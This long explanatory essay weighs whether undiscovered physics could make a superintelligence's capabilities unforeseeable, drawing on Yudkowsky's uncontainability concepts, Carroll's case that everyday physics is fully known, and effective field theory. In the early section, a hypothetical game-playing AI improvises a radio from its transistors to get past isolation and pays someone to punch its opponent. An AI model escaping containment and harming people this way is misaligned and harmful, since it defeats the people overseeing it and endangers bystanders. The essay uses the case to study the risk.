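# Could undiscovered physics give a superintelligence capabilities nobody can foresee?

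## What would make a capability unforeseeable?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that would far outperform the best humans at nearly all kinds of thinking, including science and engineering. People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence have to guess what such a system could do, and some argue that they can't foresee all of it because the system might use facts about the physical world that no human has learned yet. Many physicists reply that humans already know most of the facts that matter. The usual example in this dispute is the household air conditioner.

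Suppose someone asks a clever person of the tenth century how people a thousand years later will cool their houses. The person might sensibly suggest building the house somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. They would not suggest an air conditioner, even if they could think much faster. If they happened to draw the exact blueprint by luck, they still would not expect the machine to cool anything.

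The blueprint shows a closed loop of pipe. A motor drives a compressor, which squeezes the vapour in the loop and heats it until it is hotter than the air outdoors. The vapour then loses heat through an outdoor coil and condenses. The liquid passes through a narrow valve into a stretch of pipe at low pressure, where it boils and turns cold, and in an indoor coil the cold fluid absorbs heat from the room's air. A tenth-century reader could not tell from the drawing that all this cools a house, because they would not know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can turn a motor. Unlike the stream through the living room, the air conditioner is supplied with nothing cold, only electricity.

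The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) used a version of this story, set in the eleventh century, to distinguish a special kind of unpredictability. His article, *Cognitive uncontainability*, appeared on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, and his terms are still used.

Definitions of superintelligence vary in strength. *Superintelligence FAQ* defines it as a mind much more intelligent than any human, while *The Power of Intelligence* defines it as a system with arbitrarily large amounts of cognitive ability, memory and computing power. Even under the stronger definition, the system must obey the physical laws of our universe, and hardly anyone in the dispute denies this. However, those are the laws the universe actually has, and people can reason only with the laws they have discovered.

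### Cognitive and strong uncontainability

An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* in some domain, in Yudkowsky's sense, when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do there. A top chess program is uncontainable in this sense to a novice playing against it, but only on the board, since the program won't act outside the game. A novice who loses can also replay the game afterwards, with a teacher if necessary, and see why each move worked, because the novice already knew the rules the program was playing by.

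An agent is *strongly uncontainable* when it relies on facts its observers lack, so they would not expect its plan to work even if someone showed them all of it. The tenth-century reader with the blueprint is in the same position as these observers.

Neither property is the same as intelligence. Yudkowsky points out that an agent less intelligent than people overall can still baffle them if it searches a part of the possibilities that they handle badly. A perfect tic-tac-toe player, however brilliant it is elsewhere, can only draw against anyone who knows the basic strategy, as long as it sticks to the game. Yudkowsky imagines one that instead uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human opponent in the face. An evolutionary search program working with real transistors did once produce a circuit that acted as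 a radio.

The paper game and the real one differ in *richness*. A domain is rich, relative to some mind, if its space of options is too large and irregular for that mind to find all the best strategies, and if its known workings give no easy way to prove that some event can't happen or some goal can't be reached. Tic-tac-toe on paper is about the least rich a domain can be. Chess and Go are richer, and the human brain, the internet and the physical world are richer still. Chess between two people in a room belongs with the physical world, since a player can also annoy the opponent, drug the opponent or bribe the referee. The second condition matters most for undiscovered physics, because physics is where people have the best hope of proving that something can't happen at all.

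### Three sources of surprise

Arguments about undiscovered physics quickly go wrong when people confuse different kinds of missing facts. An *unknown law* is a fundamental particle, force or rule of motion that physicists have not yet discovered. An *unknown consequence* follows from known laws, but nobody has worked it out or observed it. A *new design* combines only documented effects, in a way nobody has tried.

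Mercury's orbit is a clear example of an effect caused by an unknown law. Its elliptical orbit slowly turns around the Sun, 43 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's mechanics implies. No calculation with Newton's laws could have explained the difference, which required general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

Public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, was an unknown consequence of known mathematical laws. The physicist Michael Nielsen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2026 interview that the idea was already implicit in the theory of computation that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church set down in the 1930s, though it went undiscovered for decades. Some newer phases of matter were also unknown consequences of known laws. In the fractional quantum Hall effect, electrons in a very cold, thin layer under a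 strong magnetic field act together as though they carried fractions of an electron's charge. Physicists first saw this in 1982, more than half a century after they developed the quantum mechanics that governs those electrons.

The hot-air balloon was mostly a new design. People had woven cloth and watched smoke rise for thousands of years before anyone in Europe combined the two to fly.

If a device is only a new design, a competent engineer with the blueprint and good reference tables can confirm that it works, even if that engineer would never have thought of it. Such a device is cognitively uncontainable at most. If the device depends on an unknown consequence of known laws, the calculation needed to check it may be too long for anyone to carry out. An unknown law is worse, because the engineer may well finish the calculation and conclude with complete confidence, but wrongly, that the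 device won't work.

Strong uncontainability therefore doesn't require new physics. Yudkowsky's definition depends on facts people don't know, and an unnoticed consequence of quantum mechanics would count as much as an undiscovered force of nature. People who invoke the air conditioner often overlook this and go straight to unknown laws, while their critics often assume that ruling out unknown laws settles the question.

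The air conditioner falls under more than one heading, depending on who is looking at the blueprint. People in the tenth century knew that lodestones attract iron, but they had no theory of electromagnetism, one of the basic forces of nature, so for them the motor depended on an unknown law. The link between a gas's pressure and its temperature follows from the laws of motion applied to enormous numbers of molecules, so it was an unknown consequence, although people then didn't know those laws either. By 1900, engineers had refrigerating machines, electric motors and fans. When the American engineer Willis Carrier designed a system in 1902 to control the air in a Brooklyn printing works, he combined effects that any good technical library covered, and his colleagues could have checked the drawings.

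The story shows that one group of humans can be strongly uncontainable to another. But the dispute is over whether the gap between people today and a superintelligence is like the gap between the tenth century and the twentieth, or more like the gap between the engineers of 1900 and Carrier, and the story can't settle that.

It is also much easier to tell afterwards than at the time whether a surprising observation points to new physics. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton was right and that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune where he told them to look. The same reasoning about Mercury led him to propose another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. In the 1990s the Pioneer spacecraft turned out to be slightly off course, and some people hoped for a new theory of gravity. The accepted explanation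 is that the craft gave off slightly more heat in one direction than in the other. Nielsen argues in the conversation with Patel that nobody can tell in advance which anomalies will require new physics, and that known physics ends up explaining nearly all of them, as it did with Pioneer. If a machine did something no engineer could explain, that alone would be weak evidence for a new law.

### The device and its effect

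The word "unforeseeable" is also ambiguous because it can apply to a particular device or to what the device can do. The tenth-century sage could not have predicted the compressor, but could easily have predicted that people would one day find a way to keep houses cool in summer.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the first problem when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor turned it down with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the difficulty with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict each of Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as it did. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted every move. They still knew that it would try to win, and they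 could predict the result of a game better than any single move.

Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and on each turn you assign a probability to every move it might make. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Your predictions for each turn are the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it has found something you missed and that your position is worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue makes you expect to win sooner. You can therefore know what outcome a capable agent is heading toward while knowing almost nothing about how it will get there.

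This helps someone planning a defence, up to a point. A building manager can filter the air against airborne disease without knowing which germ will arrive, and a bank can fit an alarm that sounds when the vault opens, whatever tool opened it. The defender needs a list of harmful effects and a way to block or detect each one, and that list may be far shorter than the list of possible devices. The method fails when an effect is missing from the list. Someone who isolates a computer by pulling out its network cable blocks signals through the cable, but not signals from Yudkowsky's improvised radio.

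Physical law sets the most general limits on effects. No machine gives out more energy than goes into it, and a defender can rely on that without knowing anything about the machine. But a limit can be true and still protect nobody. Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that great destruction doesn't always need a large supply of energy. His example is ice-nine, a fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that stays solid at room temperature and makes any water it touches freeze in the same way. One crystal dropped in the sea freezes the oceans without a large energy source, because the water passes from one arrangement to another of similar energy. Fire is a real example, since a match can burn down a forest with energy that was already in the wood. A useful bound on effects has to include everything a device might set off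 in its surroundings, which is much harder to work out than the energy in its battery.

### Arguments for strong uncontainability, and a reply

Believers in strong uncontainability usually argue in one of two ways. The first argument starts from rich domains that people only partly understand, most often human psychology. The tricks people have found for manipulating one another have often come as a surprise, and it is unlikely that they have found them all. The second argument is an induction from history. People in the twentieth century had the same brains as people in the tenth, yet could do things that people in the tenth could not have recognised as solutions. Believers infer that the present generation is unlikely to be the first to know the true laws of the universe.

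If physicists had discovered every law, the historical induction would fail, at least in the form that concerns true laws. The argument from richness would still apply, because a new way of deceiving people doesn't require new physics.

Some domains are well understood, and intelligence can't change what is impossible in them. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry very precisely and know how those rules arise from the behaviour of electrons and nuclei. They can therefore say that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold by mixing ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. Nielsen, who takes the risks of superintelligence seriously, accepts that a superintelligence won't prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or violate the laws of physics.

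The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* takes the reply further, arguing that a superintelligence may refine our physics but very likely won't overturn known laws, so its inventions may look familiar because they will be optimised under those laws. The first part is a strong claim about physics, and the second doesn't easily follow from it. The fractional quantum Hall effect, for example, broke no known law but did not look familiar to the people who found it.

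### A scale of energies

The lead-and-gold example works because of a gap in energy, and most of what physicists say about undiscovered laws involves the same kind of gap. Physicists measure the energy of single particles in *electronvolts* (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a potential difference of one volt, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is negligible in a household but large for a single molecule.

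| Energy | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 0.04 eV | Average motion of a gas molecule at room temperature |
| 1.7 to 3.3 eV | One particle of visible light |
| 3.6 eV | Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms |
| 13.6 eV | Pulling the electron off a hydrogen atom |
| 1 to 9 million eV | Binding energy per proton or neutron in an atomic nucleus |
| 938 million eV | The mass of a proton, expressed as energy |
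| 125 billion eV | The mass of the Higgs boson, expressed as energy |
| 14 trillion eV | A collision of two protons at the Large Hadron Collider, as designed |

A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so turning lead into gold means removing three protons from each nucleus. Chemical reactions rearrange atoms' outer electrons and involve a few electronvolts at a time, while the particles in a nucleus are each bound by millions of electronvolts. No sequence of chemical reactions can remove those protons, so a chemist can be very sure that an agent using chemistry alone won't turn lead into gold, even if the chemist couldn't guess the agent's plans.

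At the far end of the table, a collision in the Large Hadron Collider has roughly four trillion times the energy of a carbon bond. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory that runs it, switched the collider off on 29 June 2026 to rebuild parts of it. The upgraded machine should start in 2030 and will produce collisions at up to ten times the rate it was originally designed for, but at much the same energy.

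Everyday life takes place almost entirely in the top few rows. The physicist Sean Carroll sets a generous boundary for it, at about a billion electronvolts per particle, and argues that physicists already know all the laws that apply below that energy.

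## Why do physicists say the laws of ordinary matter are completely known?

When physicists say this, they mean that they know the rules electrons, atomic nuclei and light follow under the conditions people live in. They don't mean that they can predict what those ingredients will do when trillions of them come together. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, makes the most careful case for the claim. ("Supervenes" here means that nothing in the everyday world could be different unless something in the physics underneath it were different too.) In plain words, his argument goes like this:

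1. The laws underlying everyday life, whatever they are, very probably take the form of an *effective field theory*, a quantum theory of fields that is accurate below some energy and doesn't depend on the details of what happens above it.
2. The Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity, is a theory of this kind. It agrees with every experiment so far in the everyday regime.
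3. Within this framework, there are only two ways to change the Core Theory. You can change how the known fields behave, or you can add new fields.
4. A change to the known fields that was big enough to matter in everyday life would violate what the framework leads physicists to expect, and experiments restrict such changes too.
5. Experiments also show that any new field must be too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter in everyday life.
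6. There is therefore good reason to believe that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known.

Carroll is explicit about what he is not claiming. He doesn't think physics is nearly finished, and he expects physicists to find more particles and forces. Dark matter alone shows that the list of particles is incomplete. He also doesn't think that knowing about atoms helps much with psychology or economics, and he offers good reasons for his conclusion, not a proof. In a magazine post, Carroll, in *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood*, compares the situation to chess, where you can know all the rules without being a grandmaster. Critics had told him that nobody understands turbulence or consciousness, and he agreed with them, since those are questions about how the game goes. (The cosmologist George Ellis rejects this picture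 more deeply, arguing that higher levels such as biology have causal powers of their own.)

Carroll also says that finding a single everyday phenomenon the Standard Model and general relativity can't accommodate would refute his claim. In 1900 it was easy to find everyday phenomena that physics couldn't explain, such as why the Sun shines or why tables are solid, but he knows of none today.

That is good evidence about things people have already seen. But a superintelligence would look for arrangements of matter that nobody has tried, and a theory can fit every past observation and still fail in new conditions, as Newton's did. Carroll uses effective field theory to argue that the Core Theory can be trusted in untested circumstances too.

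### How an effective field theory works

A field is something that has a value at every point in space, as temperature does in a room. According to quantum field theory, the world consists of fields, and their vibrations come in whole units that physicists detect as particles. An electron is one unit of vibration in the electron field, and a photon, a particle of light, is one unit in the electromagnetic field.

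Physicists specify such a theory with a formula called a *Lagrangian*. It lists the fields and the ways they can affect one another, and each term has a coefficient that sets the strength of that effect. For example, one term allows an electron to emit or absorb a photon, and its coefficient is the electron's electric charge.

To calculate how likely two electrons are to bounce off each other at some angle, you add up contributions from all the ways it can happen. The electrons might exchange one photon or two. If they exchange two, the photons can share the momentum in infinitely many ways, some involving enormous momenta, and the sum comes out infinite. Physicists noticed this in the early 1930s. By the late 1940s, they had learned to absorb the infinities into the electron's mass and charge, which they had to measure anyway, and the resulting predictions were extraordinarily accurate.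 Even so, Richard Feynman, who helped invent the procedure, called it "a dippy process".

Kenneth Wilson gave a better justification for it around 1970. The infinities come from very high energies, where nobody knows the right physics. Wilson's method is to choose an energy, called the *cutoff* and written Λ, and include only contributions from below it. Physics above the cutoff still has effects below it, but they take a simple form. High energies correspond to short distances, and a process that spans a distance much shorter than you can resolve looks as if it happens at a single point. The Lagrangian already consists of terms for things that happen at a point, so the unknown physics can change only the coefficients of those terms. Experimenters can measure the coefficients without knowing where they come from.

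The cutoff is arbitrary. If you lower it, some contributions drop out of the sum, but the coefficients change to make up for them, so the predictions stay the same.

Beta decay, a form of radioactivity, provided an example before anyone had the general theory. In beta decay, a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino (the antiparticle of the neutrino, a very light particle that hardly interacts with anything). In 1934 Enrico Fermi described this as four particles meeting at a point, with one measured number for the strength of the interaction. In fact the neutron emits a heavy particle, the W boson, which then turns into the electron and the antineutrino. But the W boson's mass is about 80 billion eV and beta decay typically releases around a million eV, so the W can exist only briefly, over a distance hundreds of times smaller than a proton. Fermi didn't need to know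 about the W, because his one number included everything about it that mattered for ordinary beta decay.

Steven Weinberg, who helped build the Standard Model, arrived at effective theories differently. Rivat (2026), in *Unified Yet Non-fundamental*, a history of his early work, describes how between 1966 and 1968 he looked for a better way to calculate how slow pions, short-lived relatives of the proton and neutron, scatter off other particles. He wrote down a theory containing every interaction allowed by a certain symmetry, meaning a change that leaves the laws the same. Wilson saw an effective theory as a blurred version of a more fundamental one, but Rivat argues that Weinberg saw it as a complete expression of a symmetry, whatever lay beneath. Physicists at the time had no working theory of quarks, the particles inside protons and pions, yet the method correctly predicted how weakly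 slow pions scatter off one another.

### Why such a theory has a stated range

Newton's law of gravity doesn't indicate where it stops working. It fails where gravity is strong, which is why it gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, but for all anyone could tell from the formula, it might have failed where gravity was extremely weak, or for fast objects, or for antimatter.

Whether an effective field theory applies depends on the energy with which individual particles interact (strictly, their momentum, measured in the same units), not on the total energy of the object. A speeding train is therefore a low-energy system in this sense. If experiments have shown that a theory works for particles colliding at some energy, it should also work for those particles at lower energies in a rock, a brain or a machine nobody has built yet, provided that the basic principles behind the theory hold.

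The theory gives a less exact estimate of where its range ends. The strength of Fermi's interaction is about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ divided by the square of a billion eV. The only energy you can construct from that number alone is about 300 billion eV. Measurements of slow radioactive decays were therefore enough to show that his theory had to fail by roughly that energy. In 1983, experimenters at CERN found the W boson at 80 billion eV, well below the limit. You can use a theory's coefficients to work out the energy by which something new must appear, but it may appear at a lower energy.

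It is therefore safer to set the cutoff by experiment, as Carroll does. He puts the Core Theory's cutoff at 10¹¹ (a hundred billion) eV, which he considers a reasonable figure for the energy up to which physicists have thoroughly explored collisions between individual particles. The Large Hadron Collider's collisions have over a hundred times that energy in total, but each proton's energy is divided among its quarks and gluons.

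### What the Core Theory contains

Wilczek (2015), in *Physics in 100 Years*, uses the name "Core Theory" because physicists use "Standard Model" for several different things, and because he thinks it is perverse to leave gravity off the list of what they know. The theory's ingredients are:

- six kinds of quark, two of which make up protons and neutrons;
- the electron, its two heavier relatives and three kinds of neutrino;
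- the electromagnetic field, which holds atoms and molecules together;
- the strong nuclear force, carried by gluons, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons;
- the weak nuclear force, carried by the W and Z bosons, which lets some particles turn into others;
- the Higgs field, which gives many of these particles their mass;
- gravity, as described by general relativity where it isn't too strong.

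Gravity is "not too strong" for planets, falling apples and even gravitational waves passing the Earth, but not for black holes or the very early universe. Fewer than thirty measured numbers, such as the masses of the particles and the strengths of the forces, fix the theory's leading terms.

Most of these ingredients hardly appear in daily life, because the heavy particles decay almost at once and the neutrinos pass through nearly everything. Carroll notes that, nuclear reactions aside, ordinary objects consist of electrons and about 254 kinds of stable nucleus, which interact through electromagnetism and gravity. In another post, for Discover, he predicted that a thousand years from now people will still describe everyday matter in terms of electrons, protons and neutrons.

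### How large could the missing terms be?

Wilson's method gives the Lagrangian of an effective field theory infinitely many terms, one for every interaction that the theory's symmetries allow. Physicists have measured only some of the coefficients, so they need a reason to think that the other terms don't matter.

The reason comes from units. Particle physicists use units in which the speed of light and Planck's constant both equal one, so they can express every quantity as some power of energy. Every term in a Lagrangian has to come out as energy to the fourth power. For a single simple field φ, which itself has units of energy, the part of the Lagrangian that involves only the field's value looks like this:

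½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

Here m is the mass of the field's particle and the c's are pure numbers. The φ⁴ term already has the right units. The φ⁶ term has two powers of energy too many, so it has to be divided by the square of some energy, and the cutoff Λ is the natural choice. In a process with energy E, that term changes the result by a fraction of roughly (E/Λ)². Later terms involve higher powers of E/Λ and matter even less.

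In the Core Theory, the corrections generally begin with this square. One kind of term is suppressed by only a single power of Λ, but it affects neutrinos and has no noticeable effect on chemistry.

In chemistry, 10 eV is a high estimate of the energy per particle. E/Λ is then 10 eV divided by 10¹¹ eV, or 10⁻¹⁰, and its square is 10⁻²⁰. The unmeasured terms should therefore change chemistry by about one part in a hundred billion billion.

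Carroll's cutoff is also cautious, since it marks the limit of what physicists have tested and new physics may start at much higher energies. Weinberg (2021), in *On the Development of Effective Field Theory*, expected it to start between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ eV, where gravity or some unification of the other forces takes over. The table gives the squared correction for Carroll's cutoff and for the lower end of Weinberg's range.

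| Situation | Energy per particle | Correction if Λ = 10¹¹ eV | Correction if Λ = 10²⁴ eV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 eV | 10⁻²⁶ | 10⁻⁵² |
| Chemistry, generously | 10 eV | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| Fusion of two heavy forms of hydrogen | 18 million eV | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Edge of the everyday regime | 1 billion eV | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³⁰ |

These are rough estimates. Using the momentum of the electron in a hydrogen atom, about 4,000 eV, instead of a chemical energy gives a correction of about 10⁻¹⁵ with Carroll's cutoff, which is still too small for a chemist to notice. But at the top of Carroll's everyday regime, a correction could be as large as one part in ten thousand. The argument is therefore much stronger for chemistry, biology and materials than for high-energy nuclear physics.

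The estimates also assume that the c's are neither huge nor tiny, an assumption with a mixed record. Many physicists used a version of it called *naturalness* to predict that the Large Hadron Collider would find new particles alongside the Higgs boson. That prediction has so far failed (Rosaler and Harlander 2018, *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory*). Weinberg called it a great mystery that the Higgs mass and the energy of empty space are so small. But in both cases the real number was far smaller than expected. To disturb chemistry, one of the c's would have to be something like 10¹⁵ or 10²⁰ times larger than expected, and no one has seen the assumption fail in that way.

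### When a tiny term matters

A correction of one part in ten billion can still matter a lot if it permits something that otherwise couldn't happen, rather than slightly changing something that happens anyway.

Beta decay is the standard example of a tiny effect that is noticeable because no larger effect competes with it. The strong and electromagnetic forces can't turn one kind of quark into another, so a free neutron would last forever if they were the only forces acting on it. The weak force can do it, but the W boson is so heavy that the effect is very small. With an energy of a million eV and a W mass of 80 billion eV, the suppression factor is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Yet a free neutron decays after about fifteen minutes on average. The Sun also depends on the weak force, because when two protons fuse in its core, one of them has to become a neutron. A typical proton there takes billions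 of years to fuse, but the Sun has so many protons that it shines anyway.

The exception, the weak force, can be detected even in atoms. Unlike electromagnetism, it treats left and right differently, and physicists have measured a faint transition in caesium atoms that depends on this difference. Its effect would be too small to detect in an experiment on the strength of chemical bonds.

Physicists use this exception to look for new laws, and Weinberg explained that it offers the only real hope of detecting physics at 10²⁴ eV. The leading terms of the Standard Model happen to conserve certain quantities, but its basic principles don't require this, so the suppressed terms should violate these conservation laws. One such quantity is *lepton number*, which counts electrons, neutrinos and their relatives. The term that violates its conservation gives neutrinos a mass. You can estimate the mass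 by squaring the strength of the Higgs field in empty space, about 246 billion eV, and dividing by 10²⁴ eV. The result is 0.06 eV, close to the minimum that experiments imply for the heaviest neutrino. Weinberg thought that neutrino masses were probably the first such correction to be found, although he admitted that other physicists had already proposed them for a different reason.

A second conserved quantity is *baryon number*, which counts protons, neutrons and similar particles. If a suppressed term lets this number change, protons must eventually decay. Experimenters have watched huge tanks of water for decades without seeing a decay, which implies an average proton lifetime of more than 10³⁴ years for the most closely watched kind of decay. At that rate, a tonne of water would produce one decay in about thirty thousand years. Weinberg still expected someone to see one, because the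 early universe somehow ended up with about one extra quark for every billion pairs of quarks and antiquarks.

Proton decay also shows what a dangerous exception might look like. A decaying proton would release most of its 938 million eV of rest energy, so anyone who could speed up the decay could use ordinary matter as fuel. The term that permits the decay doesn't provide a way to speed it up, and the suppression that makes it too rare for experiments to have detected also makes it useless as fuel. But ruling out surprises from small corrections requires checking which forbidden processes the corrections might allow, as well as how large the corrections are.

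### Must low-energy physics take this form?

The whole argument depends on its first step, that whatever the deepest laws are, they look like an effective field theory at everyday energies. Weinberg gave the best-known reason for believing this. Carroll lists four assumptions behind it:

- *Quantum mechanics* holds.
- *Lorentz invariance* holds. This is the principle from Einstein's special relativity that the laws are the same for all observers moving steadily relative to one another.
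- *Cluster decomposition* holds. Experiments far apart give unrelated results, unless someone has deliberately linked them beforehand, so an experiment in Geneva doesn't depend on what is happening at a laboratory near Chicago.
- At low energies, the world contains things that behave like particles.

The argument starts with a list of particles and the mathematical operations that create or remove them. Any quantum process can be written in terms of these operations, so using them adds no new physics. Cluster decomposition then requires the operations to combine smoothly, so that distant events stay independent. Relativity requires that no interaction depend on which of two events came first if light couldn't have travelled from one to the other. The way to meet both requirements is to combine the operations into fields, each of which includes antiparticles as well as particles. Writing down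 every interaction that the symmetries allow then gives the most general theory consistent with the assumptions, and that theory can be wrong only if one of the assumptions is false.

In *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, a 1996 conference talk, Weinberg called this a "folk theorem", borrowing a phrase from the physicist Arthur Wightman. He admitted that he couldn't state it precisely, let alone prove it. His reasoning used perturbation theory, which treats interactions as small disturbances. It also dealt with particles that fly in from far away, collide once and leave, whereas particles in warm matter collide repeatedly. A stronger version of the theorem, which said that the principles lead *only* to quantum field theory, already had a counterexample in string theory, a proposed theory in which the basic objects are tiny vibrating strings.

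Weinberg replied that these problems count only against the idea that the *final* theory is a field theory. Under the weaker version, any quantum theory that looks Lorentz invariant and obeys cluster decomposition at low energies will also look like a field theory at those energies. String theory is consistent with this, and he knew of no counterexample. The restriction to small disturbances is less serious than it sounds, because physicists can also define a field theory with a cutoff directly on a grid of points and calculate by computer, even when the forces are strong. Warm matter is a reasonable concern about the derivation, but physicists routinely apply the same Lagrangian successfully to hot gases and solids.

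Weinberg was more certain of quantum mechanics and relativity than of quantum field theory, the conclusion he drew from them. In a textbook passage quoted in *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014), he wrote that a physical system that quantum field theory couldn't describe would be "a sensation", while one that disobeyed quantum mechanics and relativity would be "a cataclysm".

The philosopher Laura Ruetsche is less convinced by a common argument for the effective-theory picture. Physicists often support that picture by imagining a space of all possible Lagrangians, starting from any point in it at very high energy, and working out what the theory looks like at low energy. In 1984 Joseph Polchinski did this for a simple field and showed that, within limits, every starting point leads to nearly the same place, a small region described by only three terms. This seems to show that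 the unknown physics hardly matters. But every theory in the space is a field theory of a familiar kind, and the true high-energy theory may not be among them. *Renormalization Group Realism* (2022) argues that the old doubt, that future physics will overturn ours, therefore remains. The argument only makes it "retreat a level", from whether the current theory is right to whether the space of possible theories is complete.

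There are two main replies to Ruetsche. The first is that the folk theorem extends the list, because it covers any quantum theory that meets its assumptions at low energy, including theories that aren't field theories at high energy. This helps, but it moves the doubt to those assumptions, which could also be false. The second reply, which *Challenges to Effective Realism* develops, is to rely on direct scientific evidence instead of a survey. Experimenters can test the assumptions one by one. In 2009, for example, a space telescope recorded a burst of gamma rays from over seven billion light years away. A photon of about 31 billion eV arrived within roughly a second of much less energetic ones, so the speed of light depends on energy extremely weakly, if at all.

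The direct evidence is the stronger reply to Ruetsche's objection, although it isn't conclusive. A theory from outside the survey would have to match the Core Theory in every experiment so far but differ from it in some ordinary-energy arrangement that nobody has tried. Ruetsche is right that nothing rules out such a theory, but her objection gives no reason to expect one.

Ruetsche (2025), in *A Problem of Scale*, raises a newer doubt about the suppression itself. To compare coefficients with different units, physicists multiply each one by a power of the cutoff to get a pure number. As they lower the cutoff, some of these numbers shrink, partly because the multiplier is shrinking. If they used powers of a fixed energy instead, that part of the shrinkage would disappear. She also notes that physicists found Fermi's theory very useful, even though it consists of the kind of term that should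 fade away.

She is criticizing the usual explanation of why the Standard Model has such a simple form, and her criticism does less to weaken Carroll's argument. Fermi's coefficient has units of one over energy squared, so physicists have to multiply it by the square of the energy involved to get a probability. The result is small at low energies whichever multiplier they prefer. Fermi's term did shrink at low energies, and it was useful because no larger term was allowed that would have the same effect.

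### Carroll's loopholes

Carroll names three ways his conclusion could fail, all of them outside effective field theory. Any of these would have to be both real and controllable for a superintelligence to exploit it.

**Non-local forces.** In a field theory, the force from an object is the combined effect of its particles, which all follow the same local rules. Carroll imagines a force that depends on the arrangement as a whole, so that electrons, protons and neutrons would produce it when they form a human brain but not a cantaloupe. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully, and he sees little reason to.

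To be usable, the force would have to appear every time someone built the right arrangement and be strong enough to move something. It would also have to be absent, or too weak to notice, in all the materials and devices people have already measured. Of the three loopholes, this one most resembles the tenth-century air conditioner. But nothing in the known laws would indicate which arrangement to build, so even a very intelligent designer would probably have to find it by experiment.

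**Structured collapse.** Many physicists describe a measurement as the "collapse" of a spread-out quantum state into one outcome. Quantum mechanics gives only the probability of each outcome, and physicists normally treat which one occurs as random. The outcomes might instead follow a hidden pattern, an idea a few people have explored in trying to explain consciousness.

A usable version would let someone bias the results. Suppose a device could shift a quantum coin toss from 50% heads to 51%. About forty thousand tosses would clearly reveal the shift. Experimenters routinely collect far more data than that, so they would have noticed such a bias unless it occurred only in special conditions. Two particles can also be *entangled*, which means their results are correlated however far apart they are. If you could choose the result for one, you could send a message faster than light to whoever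 held the other. A controllable bias would therefore threaten relativity as well as quantum mechanics.

**Non-physical causes.** Carroll assumes that the world consists entirely of physical stuff obeying physical laws. If it doesn't, his argument doesn't apply. It has long been hard to explain how something non-physical could push on something physical. If a mind outside physics moved someone's arm, an electron somewhere in the brain would have to depart from the path the Core Theory predicts, and an instrument could in principle detect that departure.

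A machine could use such a cause only if the cause responded to the machine's actions regularly enough to plan around. Physicists could then measure that regularity and write an equation for it, and whatever they called its source, they would have found a previously unknown law.

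## Could an undiscovered particle or weak force still be put to use?

A superintelligence wouldn't need any of Carroll's loopholes if there were an undiscovered field that fits within effective field theory. Such a field could matter at ordinary energies if its particles were already around us, or if it were light enough to spread out from ordinary objects and pull on other objects, as gravity does.

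Carroll argues that experiments leave no room for such a field to affect everyday life. That doesn't quite settle whether engineers could use one, since radio waves are useful even though nobody notices them in everyday life.

### Why a hidden particle would show up in a collider

Suppose an unknown particle, X, can bump into electrons. In quantum field theory, the electron and the X do this by exchanging a carrier particle, Y. According to *crossing symmetry*, the formula for this collision also describes a different event, in which an electron and a positron (its antiparticle) annihilate into a Y, which then turns into an X and an anti-X. If you turn a diagram of the first event through ninety degrees and read any particle that now travels backwards in time as its antiparticle, you get the second event.

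Neutrinos are a real case. They bump into electrons by exchanging a Z boson, one of the carriers of the weak force. If you ignore the particles' spins, the amplitudes for the two events (the numbers you square to get a probability) look like this:

bumping: gₑgᵥ / (M² + q²)

annihilating: gₑgᵥ / (M² − E²)

Here the g's are the strengths with which electrons and neutrinos couple to the Z, M is the Z's mass, q is the momentum transferred in the bump, and E is the total energy of the collision. The couplings are the same in both lines, so a particle that affects electrons can also be made by colliding electrons with positrons, if the collider has enough energy. The second amplitude grows as E approaches M, and although the Z's short lifetime keeps this amplitude finite, its peak is still about 37 times the amplitude for a gentle bump.

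The Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP), which ran at CERN from 1989 to 2000, spent years at the energy where Z boson production peaks and made about 17 million Z bosons. Neutrinos passed through its detectors unseen, so physicists had to count the kinds of neutrino indirectly. The Z decays so quickly that its mass is spread over a range of about 2.5 billion eV, called its width. Every extra way it can decay shortens its life and increases that width. The experiments' final joint report, *Precision Electroweak Measurements on the Z Resonance*, describes how physicists measured the total width, subtracted the part due to decays they could see, and divided the remainder by the width that one kind of neutrino should contribute.

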